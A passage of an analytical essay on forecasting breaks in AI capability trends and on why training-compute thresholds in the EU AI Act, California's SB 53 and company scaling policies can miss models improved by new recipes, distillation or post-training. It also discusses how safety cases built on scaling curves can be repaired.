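Information that could help predict a break may exist outside the data used to fit the relationship. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2011), in *Forecasting breaks and forecasting during breaks*, distinguish information about the ordinary causes of change from information about what causes breaks. Their example is British demand for money, which depended on prices, incomes and interest rates until a law in 1984 allowed banks to pay interest on current accounts. Only someone following the legislation, and not just the economic data, had a chance of foreseeing the break.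 For AI, the equivalent would be a developer's unpublished experiments with a new training recipe, but outsiders rarely see these, and small experiments can misjudge gains that grow with scale.

Castle and colleagues say that forecasting an economic break requires getting the right information in time, including it in the model, and producing a forecast accurate enough to use. They expect very wide margins of error for a break's timing, direction and size, and had no clear example of anyone forecasting one in advance.

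*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends that forecasters compare several independent trends, such as compute growth and benchmark scores, and be less confident when the trends diverge. Scores that rise while pretraining compute stays flat would suggest a change of recipe. But the data for such comparisons are poor. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), which began as an attempt to forecast capability milestones and became an audit of the evidence, found that few records connect a model's capabilities to its compute, that new versions of benchmarks don't always keep the same scale, and that many observations come from the same few sources. Some apparent breaks could therefore come from changes in measurement.

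A wide interval can still be good enough for a decision. Suppose an evaluation team needs a year to build a harder test, and will need it once the top score has risen by 12 points. If the trend stays at 8 points a year, the chance of the score rising that much in a year is about 2%. With a 20% chance of the trend changing to 15 points a year, it is about 11%. If the team accepts a 5% risk of being late, it should start now if it thinks the chance of such a change is above about 7%. It would therefore make the same decision whether it put that chance at 10% or 30%.

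This argument works well for forecasts of a year or so, especially when starting too early does little harm. It is weaker for longer forecasts, where the interval may include both outcomes that need urgent action and outcomes that need none. The decision then depends mostly on how much harm would come from acting too early or too late. It is also hard to know whether wide intervals are well calibrated, meaning that 95% intervals contain the outcome 95% of the time. Checking this would take many forecasts made across many breaks, and AI has not had enough breaks.

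## Compute thresholds and safety arguments

Several laws and company policies use a fixed threshold for training compute, or for growth in it, to decide which models need closer scrutiny. They often require a yes-or-no answer, and a forecast gives only a range. These thresholds assume that compute tracks capability, so a model trained with a new recipe can gain dangerous abilities without crossing them.

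### The legal thresholds

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 51*, the European Commission presumes that a general-purpose model is among the most capable if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must then evaluate it, reduce any risks to the EU as a whole, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also impose the same duties on the developer of a model below the threshold if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most capable models.

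California's SB 53 sets a threshold ten times higher, covering models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025, according to the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that most of the duties apply only if the developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

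The EU's counting rules come from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). They aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. California's rules are in the definitions in its law, which Counsel Stack reproduces.

| Compute used for | EU guidelines | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Counts | Counts |
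| Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the same developer | Counts, though the rules don't name reinforcement learning | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | No rule |
| Generating public synthetic data | Doesn't count | No rule |
| Training a teacher model | Doesn't count | No rule |
| Training a reward model | Doesn't count | No rule |
| Evaluations and exploratory research | Doesn't count | No rule |

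Reinforcement learning falls under the Commission's general rule, which includes all compute that directly contributes to changing the model's parameters. The compute used to generate the model's answers during this training should count too, because those answers contribute to its capabilities. Generation uses about a quarter of the reinforcement learning compute for language models, but it can use nearly all of it in other systems. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. Generating a move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on it took about 10^11, so counting only the training step would miss more than 99% of the compute.

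In the EU, a company that modifies another company's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. DeepSeek's reasoning training added only about 18% to the compute behind DeepSeek-V3, yet the resulting model, R1, scored 6.6 points higher than V3 on Epoch AI's index. If another company had done the same training, it would have stayed well below the one-third limit. In California, a company that modifies another's model seems to count as a frontier developer only if it uses more than 10^26 operations itself.

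### Similar models on opposite sides of the line

Llama 3.1 405B took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, four times the EU threshold. DeepSeek-V3 performed at least as well with about 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the threshold. DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24, was also below it. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) estimates from chip hours that DeepSeek-V3 was about 11 times as efficient as Llama 3.1 405B, close to the ratio of the FLOP figures. The estimate doesn't adjust for differences in chips or training data, but those differences don't affect whether either model exceeds the threshold.

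This holds only if the compute estimate uses active parameters, because using DeepSeek-V3's total parameters would put it well above the threshold. The Commission offers the 6ND formula with total parameters only for dense models, and Erben and colleagues recommend using active parameters for mixture-of-experts models.

Distilled models can be much further below the EU threshold. The student in the earlier example took 10^23 FLOP to train. Even counting the most compute-intensive way of running its teacher, the total is only about 7% of the threshold.

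Counting compute more carefully can't solve the problem. Reasoning training gave early reasoning models a gain of roughly 10×, but probably added less than 20% to their training compute. Counting every operation would therefore raise the total by less than the 30% error the Commission allows in developers' estimates. Erben and colleagues propose that developers needn't track in detail techniques that together use less than 20% of training compute. This is sensible for measuring compute, but it could exempt the stage that gave those models their new abilities.

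### Raise the threshold or lower it?

If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 takes about 4 × 10^23 in 2026. A regulator who wanted to keep covering that capability would have to lower the threshold to that level. This is close to the 10^23 FLOP at which the Commission starts to treat a language model as general-purpose, so the special duties would apply to a very large number of models.

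The Act, however, compares each model with the most advanced ones rather than with a fixed level of capability, and the Commission expects that standard to rise. To keep pace, the threshold should go up as the largest training runs grow. Erben and colleagues recommend 10^26 FLOP, with reviews twice a year, so that regulators can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Their projections for the number of models above 10^25 FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, to reduce the burden on local companies. Raising it would make the other problem worse, since neither Llama 3.1 405B nor DeepSeek-V3 reaches 10^26.

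The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, such as when algorithms improve. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review among the Commission's priorities for that year. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reports that by April the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, left Article 51 unchanged. The Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models took effect a few days later, on 2 August.

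### Company policies based on effective compute

Some AI companies tied their testing to growth in effective compute, which is supposed to include the gains from better recipes. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. Anthropic aimed to set the warning level so that a model reaching it would still need about six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough.

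Effective compute is a useful trigger only if the company can measure how much a new recipe increases it. A company that estimates effective compute from pretraining loss will miss gains from reinforcement learning. A reasoning stage equivalent to a 10× increase could then exceed the sixfold margin without registering as a fourfold increase, and only the three-month rule would trigger a test.

Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy still required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, but it allowed six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements to accumulate between assessments. It measured these improvements in calendar time because the company didn't have a more precise way to measure their effect.

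Later policies rely less on compute. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped the twofold trigger and applied its framework to every frontier model it planned to release, as well as to some agents and to updates with unexpectedly large gains. It said that models could now improve often without major training runs, so it had built automated tests that could keep pace. In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy introduced risk reports every three to six months, with further discussion if the company releases a significantly more capable model in between. Anthropic made the change mainly because its tests were often inconclusive about whether a model had passed a capability threshold, and less because of scaling curves.

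### A safety case that relies on a curve

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A developer could use a scaling curve to argue that a new model doesn't need a full set of dangerous-capability tests. With invented numbers, the argument might run as follows:

1. Tests put the current model at 140 on a capability scale, and the dangerous level is 150.
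2. The next model will use four times as much training compute.
3. On the fitted curve, a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, so a fourfold increase adds 6. The next model should score about 146. **A recipe change defeats this step.**
4. Scores scatter around the curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, so the chance of reaching 150 is only about 2%.
5. The developer can therefore use the next model without repeating the full tests.

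Suppose the new model's recipe is worth 2.5 times as much compute. Its effective compute is then ten times the current model's, and it should score 150. Some real recipe changes are probably worth more, such as the earlier move to a finer mixture-of-experts design, at about 3.5×. A 10× gain, as estimated for reasoning training, would raise the score to 156. The 2% in step 4 doesn't account for such gains, because it describes how models trained with the old recipe scatter around the curve.

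Under EU rules, a developer must estimate a model's training compute before the main pretraining run and notify the Commission within two weeks if it expects to exceed the threshold. The model can't be tested at that point, but the developer can submit forecast benchmark results, including forecasts based on scaling analyses, to show that the model won't be among the most capable. The Commission strongly advises developers to add other relevant details, such as the architecture, data processing and training techniques, which would help it check whether the planned recipe matches the one behind the forecast.

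### Three ways to repair the argument

A developer can restrict a safety claim to a specific training recipe. The safety case would list the data mixture, architecture, teacher models, post-training stages and thinking budget, and would cover only models that match. Such a claim is easy to write, but it excludes most new models because developers rarely leave a recipe unchanged. Outsiders also can't check whether a model matches without details that companies usually keep secret.

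Allowing small changes would make the claim more useful, but the developer would then have to measure the gain from each change. If the gain grows with scale, it could be well below the safety case's 2.5× limit in a small test but exceed it in the full run. Sanderson and colleagues found a related problem in experiments with small language models. Techniques they expected to help mainly at large scale made the smaller models worse, and only matched the baseline as the models grew.

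Another fix is to measure capability during training. The developer saves copies of the model as training proceeds, runs quick automated tests on each, and runs full tests whenever the scores rise by a set amount. This can reveal an unexpected gain, whatever its cause, while there is still time to stop the run. The tests take compute and staff time, and waiting for results may delay training.

Tests on an unfinished model can also give scores that are too low, because the learning rate hasn't finished falling and the model hasn't had the post-training that would bring out its abilities. Giving each saved copy a short round of post-training would help, but wouldn't show everything a longer round could achieve. If the developer tests only when total compute doubles, a reasoning stage that adds less than 20% won't trigger a test. The developer should also test at each new stage of training,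 and often at the start of reinforcement learning, when scores can rise quickly.

The developer can also state in advance what would make the safety argument lapse. This might include adding a training stage, using a new teacher model, letting the model think for longer, or finding that the model has beaten its forecast by a set margin. An expiry date would cover changes that nobody noticed. Similarly, a developer must notify the Commission again if the facts behind its decision to exempt a model from the extra duties change substantially.

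How well a score margin works depends on where the developer sets it. The figures below continue the invented example, where scores have a standard deviation of 2 points:

| The argument lapses if the score beats the forecast by more than | Chance of a false alarm under the old recipe | Chance of catching a recipe change worth 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 16% | 84% |
| 4 points | 2% | 50% |

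The tighter margin is much safer, but it makes the developer run unnecessary full tests on about one model in six. With either margin, the warning comes only once the model exists. If the developer has already released the model, the warning may still come in time if the model runs on the company's own servers, where the company can restrict access, but not if anyone can download the weights. Warnings that depend on a new trend across several models come even later.

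### Gains after training ends

A model can also become more capable without further training. Epoch AI estimates that longer thinking alone improved Claude 3.7 Sonnet about as much as 3.2× the pretraining compute would have, a larger increase than the safety case in the example allows. Better tools and prompts nearly doubled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on a software benchmark. Neither legal threshold includes the compute a model uses to answer users.

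A developer therefore has to state which thinking budget and tools its safety case assumes. It can run its tests with the strongest set-up available, leave a margin for better set-ups, and repeat the tests when they appear. On its own servers, it can also limit how long the model thinks and block some kinds of use. It can't do this once people have downloaded the weights, and they can also fine-tune the model, so a safety case for an open-weight model needs a larger margin from the start.

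### Compute as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that training compute is currently the best measure for picking out models that deserve further scrutiny. Developers can estimate it before training, and outsiders can partly check it from the hardware. Large runs are also expensive, so a high threshold exempts most small companies. Capability tests are more informative, but they need a trained model and take more work.

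A compute threshold used as a first filter doesn't have to be very accurate if its mistakes are easy to correct. In the EU, a developer can ask for an exemption if its model is less capable than the model's compute suggests. Compute was very likely a major cause of frontier progress up to early 2025, and Erben and colleagues note that developers have tended to use efficiency gains to build larger models rather than to reduce compute. A threshold is therefore fairly likely to cover the first model to reach a new capability.

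A compute threshold that covers the first model with a dangerous capability is less likely to cover later models with the same capability. Suppose a developer first reaches the capability with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If the compute needed to match it falls 16-fold each year, the lower of MIRI's two estimates, other developers could do so below California's threshold after about five months and below the EU's after about 15 months. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, they could do so after about one year and three years, respectively. MIRI's estimates leave out the teacher model's compute, as the EU's counting rules largely do.

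Erben and colleagues warn of a more basic failure, in which developers keep the same base model and improve it through post-training that uses little compute. They thought this would make compute thresholds useless as an early warning, but saw no sign of it in 2025. SemiAnalysis describes something very similar at OpenAI, with 18 months of progress built on GPT-4o. This may have been temporary, since reinforcement learning now uses much more compute and so adds more to the total, and OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall quickly again in 2026. But a threshold that fails for 18 months can miss several generations of models.

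Thresholds also give developers a reason to choose techniques that the counting rules leave out. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators investigate any model that does unusually well for its reported compute, in case the developer has understated the figure. A better recipe would produce the same pattern, so a high score wouldn't prove dishonesty, but regulators would have good reason to examine the model either way.

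Compute thresholds are therefore most worth keeping where crossing one leads to capability tests and staying below it doesn't count as evidence of safety. The Commission can act on a capable model below the EU's threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, but it first has to know what the model can do. California's definition of a frontier model depends on compute alone. A second filter based on a few automated tests could cover some of the models that both laws miss, and it needn't cost much. A model's scores on a few tests often predict its other results fairly well, though they could be much worse at predicting a particular dangerous skill.
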